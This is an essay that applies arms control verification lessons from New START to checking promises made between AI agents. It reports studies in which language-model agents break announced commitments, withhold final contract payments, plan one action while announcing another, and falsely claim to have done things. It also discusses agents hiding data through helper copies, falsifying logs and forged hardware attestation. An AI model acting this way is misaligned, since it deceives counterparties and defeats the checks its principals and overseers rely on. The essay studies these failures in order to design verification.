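# Verifying commitments between AI agents: what arms control inspection can teach

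## Deals between AI agents and the problem of checking them

Verifying a commitment between AI agents means checking whether a system is keeping a promise it made on one party's behalf. Rival states have a similar problem with arms agreements. From the 1960s onward, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, developed ways to check on each other without relying on goodwill. Only some of those methods work well for software.

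An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running code, to pursue a task. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most current agents have a large language model at the core. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these agents as working in a cycle. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Because the agent works out the details as it goes, a firm can sincerely promise to deal fairly while its agent interprets the task differently. A broken promise therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone at the firm meant to break it.

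Deals with AI agents on both sides were still uncommon in mid-2026. Walmart has agents that negotiate with its suppliers, but Reid and colleagues found that people negotiated for the suppliers. ARIA, a British state research funder, has a programme called *Scaling Trust* that pays for open-source tools that would let agents negotiate with and verify one another. It plans to open a public test arena in early 2027.

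For example, firm A might hold customer data that would help firm B spot fraud. A's agent lends the data to B's agent, which promises to use it only to detect fraud, delete it after 30 days and pay in instalments. Firms already want this kind of cooperation. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection together, though Reid and colleagues note that the banks shared patterns and kept the customer data to themselves. Their caution makes sense, because a firm cannot take back data it has sent to another firm.

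### Why B has a reason to cheat

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that handing over the data costs A 2 units, the data is worth 8 to B, and the price is 5. A can send the real data or a useless file that costs it nothing, and B can pay or not pay.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the real data | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 8 |
| A sends a useless file | A gains 5, B loses 5 | both get 0 |

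This exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by cheating whatever the other does. If B pays, A earns 5 by sending the useless file and 3 by sending the real data. If B does not pay, A earns nothing by sending the useless file and loses 2 by sending the real data. If A sends the real data, B earns 8 by not paying and 3 by paying. If A sends the useless file, B avoids a loss of 5 by not paying. So both cheat and get nothing, although an honest exchange would have left them 6 units better off in total.

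In the real deal, A also has to move first, giving up 2 units before it gets anything back. Once the data is on B's machines, A has nothing left to withhold, and B chooses between 3 and 8. An agent that foresees this will refuse to lend. Even an honest B then loses the deal, because its assurances are cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody, so a dishonest B would send the same message.

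B's choice could change if A has some chance *p* of catching the breach and B suffers a loss *L* when caught. Cheating brings B an extra 5, so B does better to pay if *p* × *L* is greater than 5. If A catches half of all breaches, for example, the loss has to exceed 10. If either *p* or *L* is zero, B gains by cheating no matter how large the other is.

States have the same trouble, with higher stakes. Vaynman points out in *Enemies in Agreement* that a state can often develop weapons in secret, and a rival that wrongly trusted it to hold back may lose more than it would have spent on arming. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

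Vaynman also argues that monitoring is worthwhile when a state is unsure whether its rival will cooperate. A state that is sure its rival will cheat signs nothing, and one that is sure of its partner's restraint can do without a formal agreement. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. The two countries signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles three months later. Two firms whose agents meet for the first time are probably similarly unsure of each other, though Vaynman's evidence comes only from states.

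### Commitment, monitoring, verification, enforcement

People often confuse commitment, monitoring, verification and enforcement. A commitment is a promise about future conduct that the other party relies on, such as B's promise to delete the data. Monitoring is collecting information about what the other party does. Verification is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that party is keeping its commitment. Enforcement is penalizing a breach or preventing one.

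A could hold a complete log of B's network traffic and still not know whether B had broken its promise, because someone has to interpret the log and compare it with what B promised. A could also be certain of a breach and have no remedy. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that verification cannot substitute for enforcement and does little to deter a party that doesn't mind getting caught. But verification need not be perfect to deter, since a cheat can never be certain of going unnoticed.

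According to the handbook, verification serves to detect and deter violations, and also to let an honest party demonstrate that it complies. In the deal above, this matters to B as much as to A, because B won't get the data unless it can show that it will comply.

### The five parts of a verification regime

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, gives a standard account of how states organise verification. It lists five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

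Treaty language comes first because it tells each side what to look for. Besides setting limits, a treaty can include rules meant mainly to make checking easier, such as a ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring, a duty to keep the limited weapons at named sites, or an exchange of data. The 2002 Moscow Treaty did without most of this. It capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but it had no agreed definition of which warheads counted, and the cap applied only on 31 December 2012. Woolf observes that neither party could violate the treaty before that date. The phrase "only to detect fraud" also lacks an agreed definition. It leaves unclear whether B would break its promise by training a credit-scoring model that also flags suspicious applicants. The contract needs to settle this before anyone starts monitoring. It could also require B to keep the data on one server,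 just as a treaty can require weapons to stay at named sites.

Monitoring systems then collect the evidence. Some operate from outside the other state's territory, chiefly satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which the treaties call national technical means. Others operate inside it, including visiting inspectors, observation posts and sensors at particular sites. Analysts work out what the other side is doing by discarding irrelevant data, comparing sources and trying to resolve ambiguities. More data doesn't always help, since unreliable data can confuse an assessment that was fairly clear.

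Evaluation means deciding whether that picture shows a breach. Woolf describes it as essentially political, because the wording may be vague, the evidence will have gaps, and leaders have to decide how much a doubtful case matters. American officials changed their standard over time. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations that called for a political response. In practice the two standards were much alike, and neither promised certainty. A would also need a threshold, because deleting the data on day 31 and selling it are both breaches but hardly deserve the same response.

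That response is the resolution stage. A state that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, adjust its own forces, or in the extreme case leave the treaty. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts believed that the United States would not respond even to violations it had detected, because it lacked the means or the will. They concluded that the treaties were a bad deal however good the monitoring was. In the inequality above, they thought *L* was close to zero.

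### From satellites to inspectors, and the end of the last treaty

Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, dates the start of US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear arms to 1963. That year the two countries and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, where each side could detect a test from outside the other's territory. They did not ban underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections a wider ban would need. The 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences avoided this problem by not using inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide its forces from them. The agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites can photograph, but not the number of warheads.

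Inspectors arrived in the late 1980s. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm brought foreign observers to some military exercises in Europe. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further by opening sites on American and Soviet soil to inspection and stationing inspectors permanently outside one missile assembly plant in each country. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, added several more kinds of visit, including short-notice checks on randomly chosen missiles to confirm that they carried no more warheads than the owner had declared. Satellites and other national technical means still supplied most of the information, while inspectors confirmed it and added details not visible from orbit.

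New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps these weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath*. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no US negotiations under way with either Russia or China. Good inspection methods could not create the political will for a successor treaty, but they did give the two countries 15 years of practice under START in settling doubts about each other's forces. People designing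 checks for other kinds of agreement can still draw on that experience.

### Which of B's promises leave traces

B's payments are the easy part to check. A can see from its own bank account whether each instalment arrived by the agreed date, without any help from B. Of the checks available to A, this is the closest to satellite photography in arms control.

Deletion is harder to verify. B's agent can send a record showing that it erased the file on day 30, but even an accurate record cannot establish that no other copy exists, which is what A wants to know. A hidden copy is also harder to find than a hidden missile force, because the missiles need bases, crews and probably a factory, any of which might reveal them, while a copy of a customer file needs only some disk space.

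The restriction on use may be the hardest of the three to check. A program that looks for fraud and a program that builds a marketing list can read the same records on the same machine in the same hour. Evidence of misuse might appear later, for example if A's customers start to receive unusually well-targeted offers, but A would struggle to prove where B's information came from. Reid and colleagues list this opacity among the main risks when agents deal across company boundaries, because neither firm can look inside the other's agent, and each firm's logs remain separate unless the two have built a way to combine them.

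So A can most easily check the promise whose breach it would have noticed anyway, but it can't see the breaches that would hurt its customers. UNIDIR warns that a state in breach may use a verification system to get itself declared compliant. B could similarly make itself look reliable by paying every instalment on time, though A would learn almost nothing about the data from those payments.

### Copies and speed

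Two differences between states and AI agents affect nearly every method that A might borrow. One is that people, or other agents, can copy an agent or end it at will, whereas a state has a territory and a government that other states can find again next year. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will", which makes it hard to establish which of them did something. B's agent might create a helper and hand it the customer data. If the helper builds a marketing list and shuts down, B's agent will still have a clean log when A complains. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can currently create others without any registration, and the person legally responsible may not know they exist.

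Copying also makes a bad reputation less of a deterrent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent whose controller can easily drop one identity and start again under another. Many of these problems matter less when A knows that firm B is responsible for the agent and can sue the firm. Arbel and colleagues agree that tying each action to a human principal is essential, but they don't think it is enough, because agents will sometimes do harm that no human asked for or knew about.

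The other difference is speed. The American standard of the 1970s was to detect a serious violation in time to respond to it. That was a reasonable aim for missiles, which take a long time to build and deploy, but an agent can copy a customer file in seconds. The harm is done by the time A notices, and any remedy through contracts or courts is slow because it depends on people. A can hope to prevent or punish breaches of this kind, but is unlikely to stop one in progress.

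Speed helps the checking side a little, because A's agent could query B's deletion log every minute with almost no effort, while no inspectorate could visit a missile base that often. The check would still depend on the log being genuine, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that without robust record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify their records.

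## How AI agents treat promises that nobody checks

Given the payoffs above, we would expect B to break its promise if nobody can catch it. Language models might keep their promises more often, since they learned from human writing, in which people often keep promises against their own interest. In 2026 several groups of researchers gave models a promise to keep and a reason to break it. The models broke many of their promises, though the number depended heavily on the model, the game and the wording of the instructions.

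### Promises that the researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. In each game the players announce an action and then privately choose one, but here the researchers wrote the announcements themselves. They told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

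To measure the temptation, the researchers compared two payoffs, assuming in both cases that everyone else does what they announced:

*gain from deviating* = *best payoff the agent could get* − *payoff from keeping its announcement*

For example, three fishermen share a lake and can each catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and all three get nothing. The model has announced two fish and the others four each, which makes ten, so the lake collapses if everyone keeps their word. If the model caught one fish instead, it would save the lake and earn 1 instead of nothing, so its gain from deviating is 1.

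A breach like that is hardly a betrayal, so the researchers sorted breaches into four kinds by how they affected the agent and the group. The last column shows how often models committed each kind when the game allowed it.

| Kind of breach | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | rises | 27.7% |
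| Sabotaging | does not rise | does not rise | 19.3% |

The 38.4% figure is more informative for firm A than the 56.6% figure, because many of the other breaches hurt nobody. But the labels depend on how one measures the group's welfare. When B refuses to pay for the data, B gains 5 units at A's expense and their combined total stays at 6, so a measure based on the total would class the refusal as win-win.

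The models' reasoning mostly didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, classified the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches. In about half of them, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 30% it acknowledged the change only in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". The reasoning openly described breaking a promise or treated the announcement strategically in only 16% of breaches. It omitted the announcement in 83% of GPT-5-mini's breaches but only 19% of Qwen3-235B's.

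Some models' choices suggest that they gave the announcement no weight. In the public goods game, a player contributes between zero and five tokens to a shared pool and always earns most by contributing nothing. The researchers assigned all six possible announcements equally often, so an agent that always contributed nothing would break five out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83% at every group size. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in this game, but it also missed most of the win-win breaches in another game, so it may have been worse at spotting a gain rather than acting in good faith.

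The design gives every model the same temptations, which makes the models easy to compare. It can't show how an agent treats a promise it made itself, because these agents had made none and the prompt merely told them that they had. They also faced no penalty and would never meet the other players again, and the prompt told them that their goal was to maximise their final payout.

### A supply contract

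Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) simulated something much closer to a business deal in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their ContractSim simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in plain language, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six of the weeks and the caterer delivers in the five between them. In most versions, ingredient prices vary and some supplies spoil or fail to arrive. There are no refunds, and the parties can't talk or renegotiate after they agree.

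The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. To test separately whether the models kept contracts, the researchers wrote 180 of their own and paired each model with scripted partners. One partner kept to the contract unless the model broke it first. The table shows how often the models broke the contract with this partner.

| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
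| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer, it typically made every payment except the last. Missing an earlier payment would have ended the deliveries, but by the time the last payment was due, the caterer had delivered everything and had nothing left to withhold. A is in the same position once B holds the data. GPT-5.6 Sol finished about $22 (roughly 6%) ahead of a scripted customer that honoured the contract.

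The models defected about as often when a competent supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract as when it had a 55% chance, so the difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches. The contract's setting seemed to matter more. The researchers changed one catering scenario into a contract for AI computing services, keeping the structure but multiplying all the sums of money by 1,000. Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked defection, averaged over both roles and all partners, rose from 32% to 57%.

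Adding a sentence or two to the prompt cut defection sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1%. One version was an instruction to avoid "unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that the model wouldn't have to. Another was a warning that the game was repeated and that the model might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated one. Even the scripted honest supplier failed in 2.8% of games, so the lower figure is about as good as one could expect.

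Compliance cost the models money. With both additions, customers earned about as much as the scripted honest customer, so they mostly lost what they had gained by cheating. Suppliers earned much less than the scripted honest supplier, perhaps because they planned purchases less well. The "repeated game" was only a sentence in the prompt, with no later contract to lose. The result shows that models respond to being told about future dealings, which is weaker evidence than a test with real future dealings would give.

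### Promises that the agents made themselves

Neither of these tests required the agent to keep a promise it had made. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Lie*, in which groups of five agents played ten-round games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game and broke it 62% of the time in another. GPT-5.2 broke its word between 15% and 97% of the time, depending on the game.

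Agents sometimes became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish and letting the others share its cost. In groups mixing Claude and GPT, the agents at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Llama 4 Maverick tended to treat announcements as binding, and it did badly among agents that did not. A single Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each.

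*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. In its 20-round public goods games, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. Public messages also raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%. But agents were less honest when they could not see who had punished them, and GPT-4o's deception rate rose from zero to 2.4%.

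Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both these games and the one-shot tests. It broke between 42 and 49% of its assigned announcements in the one-shot public goods game, but hardly any of the promises it made itself over 20 rounds. Making the promises itself and meeting the same partners again may each have reduced its promise-breaking. Seyedin and colleagues also ignored small shortfalls, while the one-shot study counted any departure as a breach. The comparison still shows that a model has no fixed rate of promise-breaking that A could look up before signing.

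All these models are older than the strongest ones in use in December 2026. *From Apology to Action* (November 2026) includes GPT-5.5 and prints examples in which an agent announced cooperation and followed through, and others in which it then defected. These examples were selected, so they give little evidence of how often either happens.

### Why the agents defect

Perhaps the agents pursue the highest payoff and never notice the promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* leans towards this explanation, and the silence about the promise in the agents' reasoning fits it. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model can take account of something without writing it down. Later results count against inattention as a general explanation. In the conditions with the most breaches in *When Agents Lie*, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans. ContractSim's agents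 also tracked the contract well enough to stop complying in 89.5 to 100% of the games where the other side broke it first.

Many of the breaches look deliberate. Sajja and colleagues had a model classify each agent's first unprovoked breach based on the agent's reasoning and actions. The model labelled 94% of the customers' breaches deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'. Most of the remaining supplier breaches were planning failures, in which the agent meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash. Such failures made up most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's supplier breaches.

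An agent can deliberately breach a contract without deceiving anyone, though. In these tests, ContractSim's agents received a contract that somebody else had written, so they had made no false promise. *When Agents Lie* provides better evidence of deceit, because its agents planned one action and announced another. But its planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

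The prompts may also explain the defection. All three studies told the agents to maximise their payoff or outcome, and none of the standard prompts said that keeping a promise mattered. An agent that withholds the last payment is following its instructions literally. Adding one or two sentences to the prompt reduced defection, which is strong evidence for this explanation. The prompts probably account for most of the defection in ContractSim, but not for the differences between models, since the same customer prompt produced defection rates of 27, 44 and 90%. The obvious next test is to run these games without the instruction to maximise.

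The results are nearly as worrying even if the prompt is to blame, because a firm that sends an agent to buy something will usually tell it to get the best deal it can and may not think to tell it to pay the bill.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A can see that the last instalment hasn't arrived, but not why. It needs some idea of the cause, because a measure that works against one cause may do nothing about another.

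If B's agent lost track of the promise, B could keep a ledger of what the agent has promised and have the agent consult it before acting. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that agents also lose track of whom they owe. Smaller models kept promises after the party they owed had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone told them directly that they could. A rule about who may release a promise helped, as did a record of each promise's current status. Scanning the agent's reasoning for talk of deceit would be a poor safeguard here, because it would have missed most of the breaches in the one-shot games.

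If the instructions are the cause, B can easily fix them by adding a sentence to the prompt. But it has little reason to, because A can't see the prompt and the agent may earn more without that sentence. A would need some way to check the instructions, or a contract that penalizes B for a breach regardless of what its agent was told.

A small penalty can make an AI agent more likely to break a rule than no penalty would. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash followed a firmly worded rule 100% of the time with no penalty, 34% with a low one and 100% again with a high one. People sometimes react similarly, treating a small fine as the price of breaking a rule. The earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > 5, doesn't allow for this effect, because it implies that a small penalty may fail to deter but can't make matters worse. The experiment tested rules, not promises, but A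 shouldn't assume that a small penalty is better than none.

If the agent deceives on purpose, reminders won't help, and it may behave well only while someone is checking. In that case, A needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, or software that blocks the forbidden action.

An agent can also promise something it has no means of doing. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chat assistants for things like a reminder the next day, which an assistant cannot deliver if it runs only when the user writes. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models falsely promised to do such things, or falsely claimed to have done them, in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, did so in 4.4%. But every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made the promise and then never used a suitable tool that it had.

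B's promise to delete the data after 30 days can fail in the same way. If nothing will restart B on day 30, B cannot keep the promise, however honest B is and whatever the penalty. This is one of the few problems A can check for before handing over the data, by asking B to show which scheduled job will delete the file.

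## Declarations: stating the limit and identifying who is bound

A and B still have to agree on what "only to detect fraud" covers. States had the same trouble with terms like "deployed warhead". They agreed on definitions, and then each side declared what it held so that the other could check. New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, is a detailed example.

### What New START counted

The treaty set three limits for each country: 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent "breakout", in which a country stores spare launchers and then quickly loads them. Both countries had seven years to meet these limits.

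Under New START, a missile counted as deployed while it sat in an operational launcher. If a crew took it out for maintenance, the missile and the launcher both became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, "warhead" was only a unit of account. Each reentry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere, counted as one warhead even if the weapon was conventional.

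A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. Counting one per bomber was plainly inaccurate too, but anyone who could count the aircraft could check it.

Other rules set when an item began to count and where it could be. A new missile counted from the moment it left the factory. Land-based launchers had to be assigned to a declared missile base, and a missile outside a launcher could spend at most 30 days in transit between declared sites. Mobile launchers could still roam outside their bases, because a missile that is hard to find is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, and both countries thought that made war less likely.

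### Why one misplaced missile is evidence

Under New START, the United States and Russia each gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique serial number that could not later be changed. The two sides exchanged a database of these numbers and the weapons' locations, updated it every six months and notified each other of changes in between. They also gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which helped the other side follow it by satellite. By April 2022 they had exchanged 23,609 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

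Inspectors then checked a sample. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, and the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both used all 18 in 2011. Up to ten of the visits could be to bases with deployed weapons, where the host had to declare how many reentry vehicles each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The host could cover these to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that the inspectors could still count them.

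Ten missiles a year is far too few to establish a country's total, and as Woolf explains, the inspections weren't meant to. Suppose inspectors find five reentry vehicles on a missile. Without a declaration they have learned almost nothing, since a country may lawfully put five warheads on one missile and fewer on another. But if the host has just declared four for that missile, the declaration is false, whatever the national total. A missile whose serial number is missing from the base's list also contradicts the declaration, even if the country is well below 700.

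A country with extra missiles can therefore either mix them in with the declared ones, where a random inspection could find them, or build a secret base for them, which costs more and where a single sighting could expose the whole scheme. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says the risk that inspectors will catch a false declaration about warheads can likewise deter a country from making one.

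A mismatch doesn't prove an intention to cheat, because a clerk may have entered the wrong number. The treaty created a joint commission where the two sides could sort out such cases. Some critics cited by Woolf also argued that, because Russia supplied its own serial numbers, the United States could not be sure each one was unique. A hidden missile could pass for a declared one if the two shared a number and inspectors never saw both.

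American inspectors had also stopped counting missiles at the factory gate in Votkinsk, a check they had carried out under the 1991 START treaty. US officials replied that 15 years of START had given them a good idea of what Russia had, and that Russia was now adding only six or seven missiles a year. That answer is reasonable for missiles, but software doesn't pass through a gate where inspectors can count it, and nobody has 15 years of records on a firm's agents.

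### The same limit without the declarations

According to *New START Treaty*, a page by the nuclear-risk non-profit NTI, Russia's declared warheads fell from 1,796 at the start of 2017 to 1,444 by February 2018, when the limits took effect. The United States declared 1,350 at that point. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, citing travel restrictions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its participation and stopped sending data, though it still promised to respect the limits. The United States withheld its own data in response.

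The limits stayed in force for the next three years, but most of the checking had stopped. The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but it thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. Russia's last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549, one below the limit. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the American assessment relied on national technical means.

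So monitoring from outside could rule out a large violation but not a small one. Declarations and inspections would have reduced the uncertainty, though the State Department conceded that some doubt about the exact number would have remained. The department also did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security, which suggests that the missing precision mattered less than the loss of the treaty's procedures might imply.

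When the treaty expired in February 2026, even the legal limit ended. That month, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, Liang reports. In September, the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

### Writing a promise that B can break

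With New START as a model, A might replace the loose terms of B's promise with something like this:

| Loose term | Testable version |
|---|---|
| "the data" | the file A sends, every backup or encrypted copy, and any model trained on it |
| "only to detect fraud" | only the fraud program that B has declared to A may open the file |
| "on B's systems" | on one named server |
| "delete after 30 days" | B deletes every copy by noon on day 30 and notifies A within an hour |
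| "B's agent" | firm B, and every agent, copy, helper or later version that gets access to the file through B |

Counting a trained model as a copy is crude in the same way as the bomber rule. Some models retain almost nothing about individual customers, but A and B would have trouble agreeing on which ones. Under this rule they don't have to agree, although A would still have to find out that B had trained a model.

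The last row matters most for software. If the contract binds a particular model, B can escape by upgrading. If it binds one running copy, that copy can hand the file to a helper that isn't bound. Binding the firm and everything that gets the file through it is safer, because A can then complain without first working out which agent was responsible.

New START's negotiators had a similar worry about successors, so they wrote the definitions to cover modernised replacements. A new type of long-range missile counted automatically. If a weapon was so novel that it might fall outside the definitions, either side could take the question to the joint commission, but the owner didn't have to delay deployment while they discussed it. A should insist on a delay, because a new agent could copy the whole file before a meeting was scheduled.

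A can also put its own serial numbers on the data. Owners of mailing lists have long added invented people, with addresses that appear nowhere else, to the lists they rent out. If A puts a few such customers in B's copy and one of them receives a marketing offer, A has good evidence that the file went somewhere it shouldn't have. Because A chooses the identifiers, B can't issue duplicates, as critics feared Russia might. But B's agent might recognise the invented customers and remove them, and they won't reveal misuse that doesn't involve contacting anyone, such as training a credit model.

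### Identifying the agent

An agent's identifier is usually a name tied to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. If firm B has certified the public key as its own, A can trace a signed promise back to B.

The signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message, but not how many agents have the key. A thousand copies of B's agent could use it. This is the duplicate serial number problem again, except that copying a key is far easier than hiding a missile. B can keep the key in a chip that won't release it, so that only one machine can sign, but any number of agents might still send that machine messages to sign.

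Signed logs extend the idea from messages to records. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the text. B's agent signs each entry and regularly sends the latest hash to A. If B later rewrites an old entry, its hashes will no longer match the ones A has, so A can detect the change. But B can still log something false in the first place or leave an action out.

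Companies published several protocols of this sort in 2025, and firms could use them in 2026. Under Agent2Agent, which Google released and then handed to the Linux Foundation, an agent publishes a "card" giving its name, provider, version and skills, and the provider can sign the card. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy, and the seller can check the purchase against it. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to an online shop, and the shop looks up the agent's public key to confirm that Visa has approved the agent.

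These protocols would help A establish who is responsible for B's agent and whether the agent has permission to agree to the price. They weren't designed to show what an agent does with a file after the sale. The version number on an agent card is also B's declaration, and A can't check it from the card.

### Remote attestation

A can check which software B's server is running by remote attestation, in which hardware on the server signs a statement about the software. The usual procedure goes like this:

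1. A's agent sends the server a random number, so that B can't reuse an old answer.
2. The server's security hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. A's agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program B declared.

If the hashes match, A knows that the declared program was running when the hardware answered. This is a much stronger check than a version number, but A still has to know what the program does. A could have an expert read a conventional fraud detector's code beforehand. An expert couldn't tell from a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, whether the model will keep a promise. In the ContractSim experiments, one or two sentences in the prompt cut defection sharply, so the hash would need to cover the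 prompt as well as the model. Even then, the agent's behaviour could depend on messages it receives later.

Attestation also covers only the machine that answers the attestation request. B could run the declared program on its named server and keep another copy of the file on a laptop. A can make this harder by sending the file encrypted and releasing the key only to a program that passes attestation. B then can't read the laptop copy unless the approved program leaks the file or someone breaks the hardware's protection.

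B may own the server, in which case it may be able to break the hardware's protections. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and forge attestations, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A would do better to insist on a server run by a company that B doesn't control.

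### Whether AI has anything to count

New START worked partly because missiles are large and few. Researchers disagree about whether AI has anything comparable. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about one case, treaties on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips. States could require owners to declare where the chips are. They could then inspect the chips and use mechanisms built into them to check what they are doing.

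Baker looked at three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting US and Russian forces, and test bans. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though this record would not include a violation that nobody discovered. Weaker systems failed. An earlier system of international inspections focused on nuclear sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite these inspections.

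Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems with AI chips could be reduced to a level that states managed in the nuclear case. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system early that they could later expand. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

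Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more pessimistic. They point out that arms inspectors relied on physical measurements that independent experts could confirm. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens, and that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are too immature to settle disputes between experts. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, similarly argues that states cannot verifiably limit cyber weapons, and can at most agree to leave certain targets alone or follow norms that limit the damage.

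Baker wants to count chips, while Fujimoto and Benz want to know what a system will do. These positions are more compatible than they look, because counting chips may be feasible even if predicting behaviour isn't. The main question is whether limiting chips is a good enough substitute for limiting behaviour. The 1972 missile agreement used a similar substitute when it limited launchers instead of warheads. Chip counts may be a decent proxy for the ability to train a very large model, but they are a poor proxy for whether a system is honest.

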